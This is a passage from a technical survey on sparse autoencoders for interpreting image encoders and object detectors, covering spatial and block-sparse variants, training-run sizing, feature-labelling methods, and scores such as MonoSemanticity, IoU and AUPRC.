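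On DINOv2, with photographs from ten classes, SpaDE's best features also matched the classes better than those of the other three SAEs, and SpaDE found features for hands, faces, fish fins and dogs' ears. This comparison is less convincing than the artificial ones because the dictionaries had only 200 features, fewer than the 768 numbers in each activation. The researchers had also built SpaDE for the properties they were testing, and they considered only concepts that exclude one another, whereas in a detector "hand", "person" and "playing outdoors" can all be true of the same box.

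Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give exact conditions for ReLU features to separate a concept from everything else. One feature can do this only if the convex hull of the concept's activations (the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes) doesn't meet the convex hull of all the other activations. If several features must fire together to signal the concept, the looser condition is that no other activation lies inside the concept's hull.

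Both conditions matter for broad categories and their members. If the detector's dog activations enclose those of some wolves and foxes, no combination of ReLU features can pick out exactly the dogs, although one feature might still pick out animals as a group. Zhang and colleagues note that dividing a concept among more features therefore doesn't always help. Their theorems establish when suitable features can exist, but training may still fail to find them.

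All this weakens negative results for detectors. If a TopK SAE trained on Grounding DINO had no feature for people playing, the detector could still represent the concept in a shape that TopK features can't match.

### Neighbouring patches and fragmented concepts

The SAEs above treat every activation vector as a separate case. Mencattini and colleagues object that neighbouring patches usually show the same thing. They prove that shuffling an image's patches, with activations and features moved together, leaves the ordinary SAE loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour one feature that covers a whole dog over several that cover scattered parts of it. In DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than random patches from the same image did, so the ordinary SAE ignores spatial structure that is present in the activations.

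Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the features into two groups. Smooth features describe what a patch shares with its surroundings, and the encoder estimates them from the 12 nearest patches without looking at the patch itself. The others describe what is particular to the patch, such as an edge or a small object. A penalty on the squared difference between neighbours' smooth activations discourages fragmentation. If one smooth feature is active at strength 1 on four patches in a row across a dog, the penalty is zero. If two features take turns, each of the three neighbouring pairs adds 2, for a total of 6. An ordinary SAE would have the same loss in both cases if it reconstructed the patches equally well. A matching penalty pushes the other group towards local contrast.

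On artificial data with known concepts, the researchers ran 300 matched comparisons for each of four sparsity rules. Spatial-SAE had a higher F1 score in every comparison with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% of those with ReLU. It always reconstructed the activations less well, except with JumpReLU, where it always reconstructed them better.

These win rates overstate the benefit of the spatial penalty. In the artificial tests, Spatial-SAE was given the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the ordinary SAE was given only their sum. In a further test with TopK, having the separate parts was enough to beat the ordinary SAE on F1 in 98% of configurations, even without the penalty. Adding a weak penalty improved F1 in 91% of configurations, by up to 6.9 percentage points. A strong penalty often worsened results when the researchers varied the sparsity and size of the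 dictionary.

In the DINOv2 experiments, the encoder had to estimate both parts from the activations, so the results don't have this problem. Mencattini and colleagues took the best single feature for each labelled class in a set of scene photographs and expressed its F1 as a percentage of a linear probe's. With TopK, this percentage averaged 57.5 for the ordinary SAE and 65.4 for Spatial-SAE. The share of variance explained fell from 70% to 52%, with most of the loss in fine detail that changes from patch to patch. They argue that concepts aren't found in such detail. This is more plausible for grass and walls than for hands and phones, which may cover only a few patches.

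The method needs a grid, so it would fit a detector's backbone or encoder better than its queries. But the objection applies to queries too, since an ordinary SAE treats the queries for the person, the ball and the dog as unrelated. Overlapping or nearby boxes could replace neighbouring patches, though none of these experiments tests this.

### Concepts that vary continuously

Another objection is that a concept may not be a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with a continuous range of values, such as temperature, colour and age, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved surface of few dimensions, which they call a manifold.

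An SAE can handle a manifold in three ways. It can use a small, fixed group of features whose combined directions contain the whole manifold (capture), give each region of the manifold its own features (shattering), or use many overlapping features with no compact group among them (dilution). On artificial manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, a TopK SAE came closest to capture at about $k = 4$, which was also the sparsity of the data. Smaller values of $k$ led to shattering and larger ones to dilution.

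Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on Llama, including TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. On average, reconstruction of a manifold kept improving until the SAEs used many more features than the manifold has dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. When the concept was the calendar year, most of the SAEs had some features that fired on every tenth year, matching the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Nobody would recognize the concept "year" from one of these features alone. The researchers recovered some whole concepts by grouping features according to which ones fire together or exclude one another, but they describe this as a workaround, because features with mixed roles make the groups less distinct.

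This evidence comes from a language model, but visual concepts also vary continuously: hands in angle and grip, and people in posture and distance. The driving models described earlier had several features for a car ahead, at different distances, as expected if an SAE splits a continuous concept into several features. Searching a detector for the single best hand feature could therefore miss the concept even if a group of features represents it well.

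The block-sparse featurizer is a proposed remedy. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version in which the dictionary consists of small blocks of directions, and each activation is a sum of contributions from a few blocks:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a vector of a few numbers rather than a single number, and $S$ contains the $k$ blocks whose vectors are longest. In a block for hands, the length of $z_g$ could indicate whether a hand is present, and its direction could indicate the hand's pose. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that blocks used about three dimensions on average in the image encoder DINOv3, which suggests that a single direction was not enough to represent many of the encoder's concepts.

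In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared blocks with ordinary SAEs on three models that predict driving scenes and choose actions. They also built spatialBSF, a version in which a block can contribute to neighbouring positions. The table gives averages over nine layers, three from each model. The localisation score is the F1 of the best single feature or block for cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights.

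| Method | Variance explained | Localisation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.680 | 0.238 |
| Matryoshka TopK SAE | 0.668 | 0.337 |
| Block-sparse, with shared encoder and decoder directions | 0.744 | 0.331 |
| spatialBSF | 0.755 | 0.348 |

The comparison gives blocks an advantage. Every method could use 64 units per position, but a block has four numbers and a feature has one, so the block methods had 256 numbers and the SAEs had 64. This probably explains part of the blocks' better reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE came close to the blocks on localisation with a quarter of the numbers, so changing the loss may help as much as changing the unit. The validation set had only 66 images, with automatically generated labels, so small differences in the table may be noise.

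The best evidence for letting blocks contribute to neighbouring positions comes from roads. On a smaller training set, the F1 for roads rose from 0.58 to 0.65 with this sharing. Shuffling which positions counted as neighbours lowered it to 0.51. However, roads are large and continuous, so the gain may not carry over to hands.

### Sizes for a run on Grounding DINO

The table describes a realistic run on the object queries of one decoder layer, using the COCO 2017 training images and a fixed prompt that lists COCO's 80 classes.

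| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per image | 900 | Liu and colleagues |
| Numbers per query | 256 | Liu and colleagues |
| Training images | 118,287 | size of the COCO set |
| Query vectors | 106,458,300 | 900 × 118,287 |
| Storage | 54.5 GB | at 2 bytes per number |
| Expansion factor | 16 | assumed |
| Dictionary size | 4,096 | 16 × 256 |
| $k$ | 32 | assumed |

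The SAE is small, with about 2.1 million weights. If all features fired equally often, each would fire on about 832,000 vectors. Reading the encoder instead would produce more than 10,000 vectors per image, or over 1.18 billion in total, and require more than 600 GB of storage.

With about seven labelled objects per image, fewer than 1% of the 106 million queries, roughly 830,000, correspond to a labelled object. A concept that applies to one labelled object in a thousand would have only about 830 examples. Since the loss counts every vector equally, the SAE could achieve a low loss by mainly describing background. It would be sensible to keep all the confident queries and only a sample of the rest, and to report the confidence threshold.

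The evidence on how large $k$ should be is mixed. In CLIP, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* counted 300 to 700 active features per patch, against 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2, so $k = 32$ could be far too low for image vectors. But when Mencattini and colleagues raised $k$ from 8 to 256 in ordinary TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the variance explained rose from 61% to 91% while the match with labelled classes, relative to the linear probe, fell from 58% to 48%. Neither result comes from detector queries, so it would be worth training with several values, such as 8, 32 and 128.

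### Checks to report after training

Reconstruction error is easiest to interpret as the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. A detector needs separate figures for queries with and without an object. Suppose an SAE trained on all the queries scores 0.95 on the empty ones and 0.50 on the rest. If the two groups vary about equally, the combined score is still about 0.95, and it hides the failure on the queries that matter.

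A dead feature is one that never fires on a held-out sample. The count depends on the sample, since a giraffe feature may look dead on street photographs. A report should therefore state how many vectors it used. Mencattini and colleagues kept the share of dead features below 0.4% by adding a loss term that pushes inactive features to fire. Nandigramwar and colleagues used an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues, which trains dead features to predict the reconstruction error left by the others. A low share of dead features shows that the SAE uses its capacity, but a feature that fires may still be meaningless.

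The remaining check is whether the detector still works with the reconstructed activations. This means replacing each query vector at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction (after undoing any normalisation), running the later layers as usual and measuring average precision on held-out images. The main text of BlueGlass does not report this measurement for Grounding DINO.

A detector can score well on this test even when the SAE's reconstruction is poor, because later decoder layers may correct it using the image, and the position part of each query stays intact. The score should therefore also be compared with a lower reference point, such as the average precision when every query vector is replaced by the average one. Suppose the detector scores 48 normally, 40 with the SAE's reconstruction and 30 with the average vector. The SAE has then preserved 10 of the 18 points that depend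 on the replaced vectors, or 56%, whereas comparing 40 with 48 would suggest 83%. Separate results for each class would show whether the loss falls mainly on small, hand-held objects such as phones and knives.

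## Naming what a feature responds to

Training an SAE produces features without names. To label one as, say, a hand feature, a person or a language model has to look at boxes on which the feature fires and propose a name. How reliable that name is depends largely on which boxes they look at.

### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers usually name a feature by running many images through the model, collecting the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly, and writing down what they have in common. The number of examples is often small. Nandigramwar and colleagues looked at 64 boxes per feature. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, used the top five images, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of language models, used the top ten sentences.

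Suppose a feature fires 10,000 times, and all of the top 64 boxes show a hand but only 30% of the other 9,936 do. The label "hand" is then right for about 3,045 firings and wrong for about 6,955, but anyone who looks only at the top 64, which are 0.64% of the firings, will see no errors.

A random sample of 64 firings would have shown about 19 hands, which would have made the problem obvious. If all 64 had shown hands, we could be 95% confident that the label fits at least 95% of the firings. Checking 64 boxes is therefore enough, as long as they are chosen at random rather than from the top. In the Grounding DINO run sketched above, the average feature would fire on about 35,000 of the 4.5 million validation queries, so the top 64 would be only 0.18% of its firings.

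A feature's top examples also don't show which images it misses. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, whose 60 most strongly activating images suggested that it detected monarch butterflies. But monarch images appeared across the unit's whole range of activations, and 72 of them (5.8%) had an activation of zero.

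The label can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that most activated many neurons in a language model formed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern could change from one dataset to another. The paper recommends using several datasets. If a feature is labeled "hand" based on COCO photographs, the label should at least also fit the photographs from another source that most activate the feature.

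### Testing a label on new boxes

A better procedure treats the label as a prediction. For the feature with 10,000 firings, it could go like this:

1. Sort the firings by activation into ten bands of 1,000 and draw 20 boxes at random from each band.
2. Add 200 boxes on which the feature doesn't fire, mostly from queries that the detector is confident about, since empty background would make the task too easy.
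3. Divide the boxes into two halves by photograph, so that two players from one football match can't end up on opposite sides.
4. Write the label from the first half.
5. Give the label, without the activations, to someone else, who predicts for each box in the second half whether the feature fires.

Results should be reported for each band of activation strength, because a single average would hide differences between bands. A label may fit nearly every strong firing but few weak ones. Such a label can still be useful if it comes with a threshold.

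The evidence for using more than a feature's strongest activations to label it comes mainly from language models. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), labels scored significantly better when the model writing them was given examples from the whole distribution of activations, or a fixed number from each part of it, than when it was given only the top examples. Using 60 examples instead of 10 changed the scores by only a few hundredths. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in these scores, so results from studies with different pipelines are hard to compare.

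Chiaburu and colleagues applied the prediction test to image encoders. They cut each image into a 4-by-4 grid and had one model describe each square. They then gave a language model the descriptions and activations for five of a feature's top ten images, and it proposed a label. It used only the label and the descriptions to predict the activations in the other five top images and in five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect.

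Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across combinations of encoder, dataset and SAE. Shuffling the descriptions brought the score for one of the better combinations down to about zero, so the labels carried information. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the descriptions may have left out whatever the feature responds to. In a survey of 16 people, the model's scores on individual images correlated with the people's at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

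This test still leaves out the middle of the activation range, so it can miss that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature fires on dogs and someone labels it "animal". The top images all contain dogs, and most random images contain no animal, so "animal" predicts both groups very well. The sample seldom includes the cats and horses that would reveal the mistake.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) measured how often such mistakes lower a label's score, using two layers of a scene classifier. One test removed some of a label's correct cases, as if the label were too narrow, and the other added extra cases, as if it were too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Correlation over all the inputs fell at least 99% of the time in both, but correlation over top and random inputs fell only about half the time when the label was too broad. The share of firings that a label covers was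 a worse score still, because it never falls when the label gets broader, so even "thing" would score highly for every feature.

### Dog's head, dog, animal or park

If a feature's top boxes all show dogs in parks, facing the camera, the labels "dog's head", "dog", "animal" and "park" fit every box. More boxes of the same kind won't help us choose between them. We need boxes that only some of the labels fit.

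| Box | Dog's head | Dog | Animal | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a park, head visible | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog in a park, head hidden | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog indoors, head visible | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cat indoors | no | no | yes | no |
| Bench in the same park photograph as a dog | no | no | no | yes |
| Bench in a park without a dog | no | no | no | yes |

Any two of the labels differ on at least one row. A dog feature should fire on the first three rows, an animal feature on the first four, and a park feature on both benches and the dogs outdoors. A feature for dogs in parks would fire on only the first two rows, and none of the four labels would be right. With 50 boxes per row, the standard error of each firing rate is at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a feature that fires on most cats from one that does not fire on them.

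These boxes can all come from existing photographs. COCO labels dogs, cats and benches, so a person would only have to check whether the head is visible and where the picture was taken. The text prompt should stay the same throughout, because otherwise a difference in response between dogs and cats could come from the prompt's wording. Matching the boxes for size would also help, since a dog with its head hidden may tend to be smaller or partly behind something.

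How the labeller sees the boxes can also affect the level of the label. A tight crop around the dog removes the park, which is hard to ignore in the full photograph. Lanza and colleagues faced a similar problem with a vision-language model. An earlier method blacked out every patch where a feature was inactive before asking another model for a label. They argue that this removes too much context, so they kept the mask but added a question and answer about the picture.

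The new method's labels matched the images better. When CLIP was used to score the matches, the images' own label ranked first among all the proposed labels 45% of the time, compared with 15% for the earlier method. The real gain is probably smaller, because the new method proposed fewer visual labels, which makes it easier to rank first. With the new method, CLIP's match scores rose from 18.8 to 26.6 for scenes but fell from 23.2 to 20.9 for parts. This would make sense if context makes scenes easier to name and parts harder, but the scores from ALIGN, the second scoring model, were almost identical for both methods. For a detector, the simplest precaution is to show each box twice, once cropped and once marked in the full photograph.

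### Features that fire away from their object

The table includes two benches because a feature can depend on an object without firing on it. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and examined which features mattered most for recognising each class of object. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three included what they call an "Elsewhere" feature, which fired on the patches around the animal but not on the animal. When they masked the animal, the feature stopped firing on the surroundings.

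Someone who saw only the active patches would probably label such a feature "grass" or "background". A heatmap would be just as misleading, since it would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by the grass. Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a kind of conditional negation: the object is present, but not at this patch. The masking supports the claim that the features depend on the animal. The interpretation as negation is more speculative, and they demonstrate it with selected examples.

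Object queries might have similar features, since they aren't limited to what is inside their boxes. In the table, such a feature would fire on the bench near the dog but not on the bench in the park with no dog. If it also fired on the dog's own box, "photograph with a dog in it" would be a better label.

Another way to find out is to trace the activation back to its cause, as Han and colleagues did for their "Despair" feature. A similar method applied to the bench's query might identify the dog as the cause.

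Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that have no location in the image, because they fired only on DINOv2's registers, which don't belong to any patch. The ones they inspected seemed to respond to lighting, motion blur, lens effects or artistic style. In a detector, a feature for evening light could fire on a dog, a bench and a bicycle in the same photograph, and a labeller would have to compare photographs to notice what these boxes share.

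### Automatic descriptions of visual concepts

People can't label thousands of features by hand. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a Microsoft Research study, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared ways of having a multimodal language model write the labels. They trained Matryoshka SAEs separately on three sets of images, which were computer-generated faces, microscope slides of tumour tissue, and satellite pictures. The SAEs took as input the vector an image encoder produces to summarise a whole picture, so none of the features belonged to a box or a patch.

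The test of a label's faithfulness used up to 100 held-out images on which the feature fired and up to 100 on which it didn't. GPT-4.1 was given the label and classified each image by whether the label applied. The score is the F1 of these classifications against whether the feature fired, in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

Going from one example image to 24 raised the score from 48.2 to 60.9 for faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 for tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 for satellite pictures. Putting the images into grids worked best for faces, while showing them separately worked best for tissue and satellite pictures.

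The best activation range varied too. For faces, labels improved when the examples came from the top 10 or 20% of firings. For tissue and satellite pictures, examples from roughly the upper half worked better, and using only the most extreme ones lowered scores by about six points. Meissen and colleagues give the example of a feature for pale staining, which may fire most strongly on empty slides that don't show what it usually responds to. COCO's everyday photographs also include many odd cases, so the tissue and satellite result is probably more relevant to them than the result for faces, which are all aligned and generated by the same software.

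They also varied the comparison images, on which the feature doesn't fire.

| Comparison images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Real images chosen to be similar | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated, with only the concept changed | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Generated comparisons worked best for faces, where a model can remove a pair of glasses without changing the rest of the picture. They worked worst for tissue. It also isn't clear what a satellite picture of open water should look like with only the water removed. Hands may be easy to remove in the way glasses are, but playing outdoors may pose the same problem as open water.

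The poor result for similar real images is a reason to be careful with contrast sets. The researchers chose these images automatically, by shifting a picture's vector along the feature's direction and finding the nearest real picture. They conclude that real pictures that differ in only one concept are rare. The dog table avoids part of this problem because people choose the boxes by their labels and each row varies a known property across many boxes instead of relying on perfect pairs.

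Even the best settings left many features without a good label. Of the 512 features for faces, 281 scored below 75 with both random and generated comparisons.

A good score doesn't guarantee the right label either. Meissen and colleagues tested the pipeline by having it name linear probes for 14 known attributes of the faces. The generated labels scored 85.2 on average, close to the 88.2 of the true labels. But the pipeline named the probe for red lipstick "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the one for dark hair "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

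They explain how this can happen with a short calculation. Suppose a feature tracks its true concept with an F1 of $\phi$, and a wrong label overlaps with the true concept to a degree $c$, meaning that a share $c$ of the cases of each are also cases of the other. If the feature's errors are independent of this overlap, the wrong label scores about

$$F_1 \approx c \cdot \phi.$$

If a hand feature has $\phi = 0.95$, 80% of hands appear with a phone, and 80% of phones appear with a hand, the label "phone" scores 0.76 for that feature. A feature that tracks phones with an F1 of 0.76 would get the same score. Telling the two features apart requires examples of empty hands or unheld phones.

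### Cases that a feature misses

Testing on equal numbers of firing and silent images can also overstate how well a label matches a feature. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 boxes, and the label "hand" fits 80 of those 100 and 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. In a balanced test with 100 boxes of each kind, the label would fit 80 of the firing boxes and 5 of the silent ones, for an F1 of about 0.86. But in the full set, the feature fires on only 80 of the 575 boxes with a hand, or 14%.

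In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied this weakness directly, though only in language models. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those that already activate it. To estimate it, they collected 15 activating texts for each feature, most of them top examples, had a language model write ten more with the same properties, and measured the share of new texts on which the feature fired. The method doesn't use a label, so a badly worded label can't cause a low result.

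Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard prediction test, most fired on more than half of the new texts. But 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

The generated texts might have been bad imitations, so people who didn't know where the texts came from rated 62 that had failed to activate a feature. The raters found 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had to leave out features that were rare or that stopped firing when the texts were shortened. In the widest SAE, this removed 79% of the features, and the remaining features may be simpler than average.

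Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. If the same happens in detectors, a wider dictionary could produce more convincing sets of hand boxes while each hand feature misses more hands. Nobody appears to have measured this. A first test could take existing boxes that people judge indistinguishable from the feature's examples and count how many activate it, which wouldn't require an image generator.

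### The MonoSemanticity score

Some researchers skip the label and ask only whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, presented a score for this at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They take a large set of images and a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between every two images. They then rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$, the score is

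$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the feature's rescaled activations on the two images. Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of dogs, 0.1 on a picture of a phone, and 0 on everything else. The dogs have a similarity of 0.9, and the phone has a similarity of 0.1 to each dog. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.738 / 0.98, or about 0.75. If the activation on the phone were 1, the score would drop to 0.35.

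Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgement by showing people the top images of two units and asking which set was more focused on one thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each answered three times. The majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8, so a small difference in score means very little. The participants saw only top images, so the study doesn't establish that people would find the rest of a feature's firings equally coherent.

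SAE features scored far higher than CLIP's original units. In the encoder's last layer, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored 0.57, or 0.82 with Matryoshka training, even though the SAE had no more features than the layer has units. Part of this gap may come from the rescaling. Original units have a positive or negative value on almost every image, so rescaling gives nearly all images a middling weight, and the score approaches the average similarity of random images.

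Sparser SAEs had higher scores but reconstructed the activations less well. With Matryoshka SAEs, the variance explained fell from 74.9% with 50 active features to 31.3% with one, and the researchers chose 20 as a compromise. The best single feature generally scored higher in wider SAEs and reached 1.00 in the widest, which had 64 times as many features as the layer has units. But scores across the whole dictionary rose only up to four times the layer's width and then declined. A perfect score may also mean only that a feature fires on a couple of nearly identical pictures.

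The score measures how coherent a set of pictures is. It can't be used to decide whether the right label is "dog's head", "dog" or "park", because the same pictures get the same score under any label. It also tends to be higher for narrow concepts. Pictures of dogs resemble one another more than pictures of animals do, so a flawless animal feature would normally score lower than a flawless dog feature, and a feature for people playing outdoors might score lower still. This is presumably why some researchers use the score as a proxy for abstractness, although a low score can equally come from a feature that responds to unrelated things.

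A coherent feature doesn't necessarily have a label that predicts well, either. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the MonoSemanticity score and their prediction score across 27 combinations of encoder, dataset and SAE. Their SAEs, trained on patches, had average MonoSemanticity scores between 0.0004 and 0.106, well below the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SAEs trained on whole images. The scores may be low partly because they assigned each image the feature's strongest activation on any patch but still measured similarity between whole images. Two photographs can both contain a hand and otherwise have nothing in common. For a detector, comparing the contents of the boxes would make more sense, although it would miss whatever a query has picked up from outside its box.

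## Scoring features against labelled parts, objects and scenes

When someone names a feature after looking at a sample of boxes, they are guessing that the name fits all the other boxes too. Researchers can check the guess on thousands of images by using datasets in which people have already labelled hands, dogs and parks. The check includes images where the feature should have fired but didn't.

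### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection, from 2017, set the pattern for these tests by scoring units against textures, parts, objects and scenes with one procedure. For each unit of a convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. They enlarged the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the photograph and marked every pixel above that threshold. They then compared the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that carries a given label, adding up over the dataset:

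$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels shared by a unit and a labelled concept, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, hands cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25 and the F1 score is 0.40. In general, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank labels in the same order.

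Some images in the merged dataset lack some kinds of label. A photograph without part labels may still show a hand, so Bau and colleagues computed a part's score only over images with at least one labelled part. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching label if its IoU with that label was above 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

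*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that claims made for the method are stronger than its results justify. Even the best units shown as examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30. In the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units exceed 0.04, and only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit.

The threshold explains part of this. A unit that marks 0.5% of positions can't score more than about 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct. The limit is lowest for scenes and textures, whose labels cover full images in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). A unit that recognises kitchens by the stove might mark 2% of each kitchen's pixels, and it would score 0.02 for "kitchen" even if it never fired anywhere else. Overlap is a reasonable score for parts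 and objects, but for scenes it is better to compare whole images.

The results also depend on the dataset's vocabulary. Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 strongest image regions for units of a scene classifier and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by people. The dataset had too few words for what the early units responded to. It also covers general terms poorly, because the researchers excluded 29 very general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car", when merging labels. One unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, fired on both horses and dogs, so every dog counts as an error in its score for "horse".

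For a detector, this procedure would work on the feature grids of the backbone and encoder. Object queries have no activation map to compare with an outline, so scoring their features requires labels for boxes or images.

### Scores for rare concepts

Most concepts are absent from most boxes, so some common scores, such as accuracy, are useless. If 100 of 10,000 boxes show a hand, a feature that never fires has an accuracy of 99%, because it is correct for the 9,900 boxes without one.

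The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has a less obvious problem, which is that it can be high even when the highest activations are all on boxes without hands. AUC is the probability that a random box with a hand has a higher activation than a random box without one. Suppose 100 boxes have hands and 10,000 don't. If 100 boxes without hands have the highest activations, followed by all 100 boxes with hands, the AUC is still 0.99. Average precision, also called the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), is more informative here. It averages the precision at each box with a hand, going down the list from the highest activation, which gives about 0.31.

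*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 scores with labels that were too narrow or too broad, and only F1, IoU, AUPRC, cosine similarity and correlation over all inputs passed. Accuracy and AUC failed mainly because of rare concepts. When a unit fired on more than 10% of inputs, nearly every score could detect a label that was too broad.

A second test used units whose concept is known, such as the outputs of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked the right label above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81, AUC 0.77 and accuracy 0.72. Scores that use activation strength did somewhat better than those that use only whether the unit fired, so reporting AUPRC alongside F1 makes sense for SAE features.

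### Matching a concept to one feature or several

Because an SAE may divide one concept among several features, Klotz and colleagues score both the best feature and a small group of features. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, works as follows:

1. Replace each feature's activation on each image with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
2. Compare every feature's ones and zeros with the labels for one concept, and take the best match. For the single-feature score, this is the feature with the highest F1, and the procedure ends here.
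3. For the group score, set aside the images with the concept that the chosen feature has already found. Then look for the feature that best matches the remaining ones.
4. Count the group as firing if at least one of its features fires. If the new feature doesn't raise the group's F1, leave it out and stop. Otherwise, return to step 3 until the group reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

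Suppose a concept is present only in images 1 to 6 of 12. A feature's correct firings are those on images 1 to 6, its false firings are those on images 7 to 12, and its misses are the images from 1 to 6 on which it doesn't fire. Its F1 score is twice the number of correct firings, divided by the sum of twice the correct firings, the false firings and the misses.

| Feature | Fires on images | Correct | False | Missed | F1 |
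|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 4, 5, 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

The procedure picks A first, which misses images 4, 5 and 6. It then adds B, which fires on two of them and raises the F1 to 0.83. A third feature that fires on images 6, 8 and 9 would cover the last missed image but add two false firings. The F1 would fall to 0.80, so the procedure stops at A and B.

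The algorithm joins the features with a logical OR, but the printed formula for the overall score has an AND sign. A and B never fire on the same image, so joining them with AND would give a group that never fires and has an F1 of 0. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, because Klotz and colleagues also use OR when they test how groups respond to edited images.

Grouping the features with the highest individual scores works badly. Suppose feature D fires on images 1, 2, 3 and 8. Its F1 of 0.60 is higher than B's, but adding it to A adds only a mistake and lowers the F1 from 0.67 to 0.60. Such groups also did worse on COCO. For a Matryoshka SAE, groups of the ten best individual features scored 0.08 with 256 features in the dictionary and 0.16 with 2,048, while groups of up to ten features chosen step by step scored 0.34 and 0.40. These scores, like the results below, have an untrained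 SAE's score subtracted.

Step 1 discards information because it treats barely active and strongly active features the same. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately, so that features get no credit for distinguishing several concepts by how strongly they fire. However, a feature that is clear when it fires strongly but noisy when it fires weakly also gets a low score, although a higher threshold might make it useful.

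### Bird attributes and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues applied the method to whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, so their results don't concern a detector. As concepts, they used the 312 attributes labelled in CUB's bird photographs, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and the object classes in COCO. They trained four types of SAE on each dataset, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

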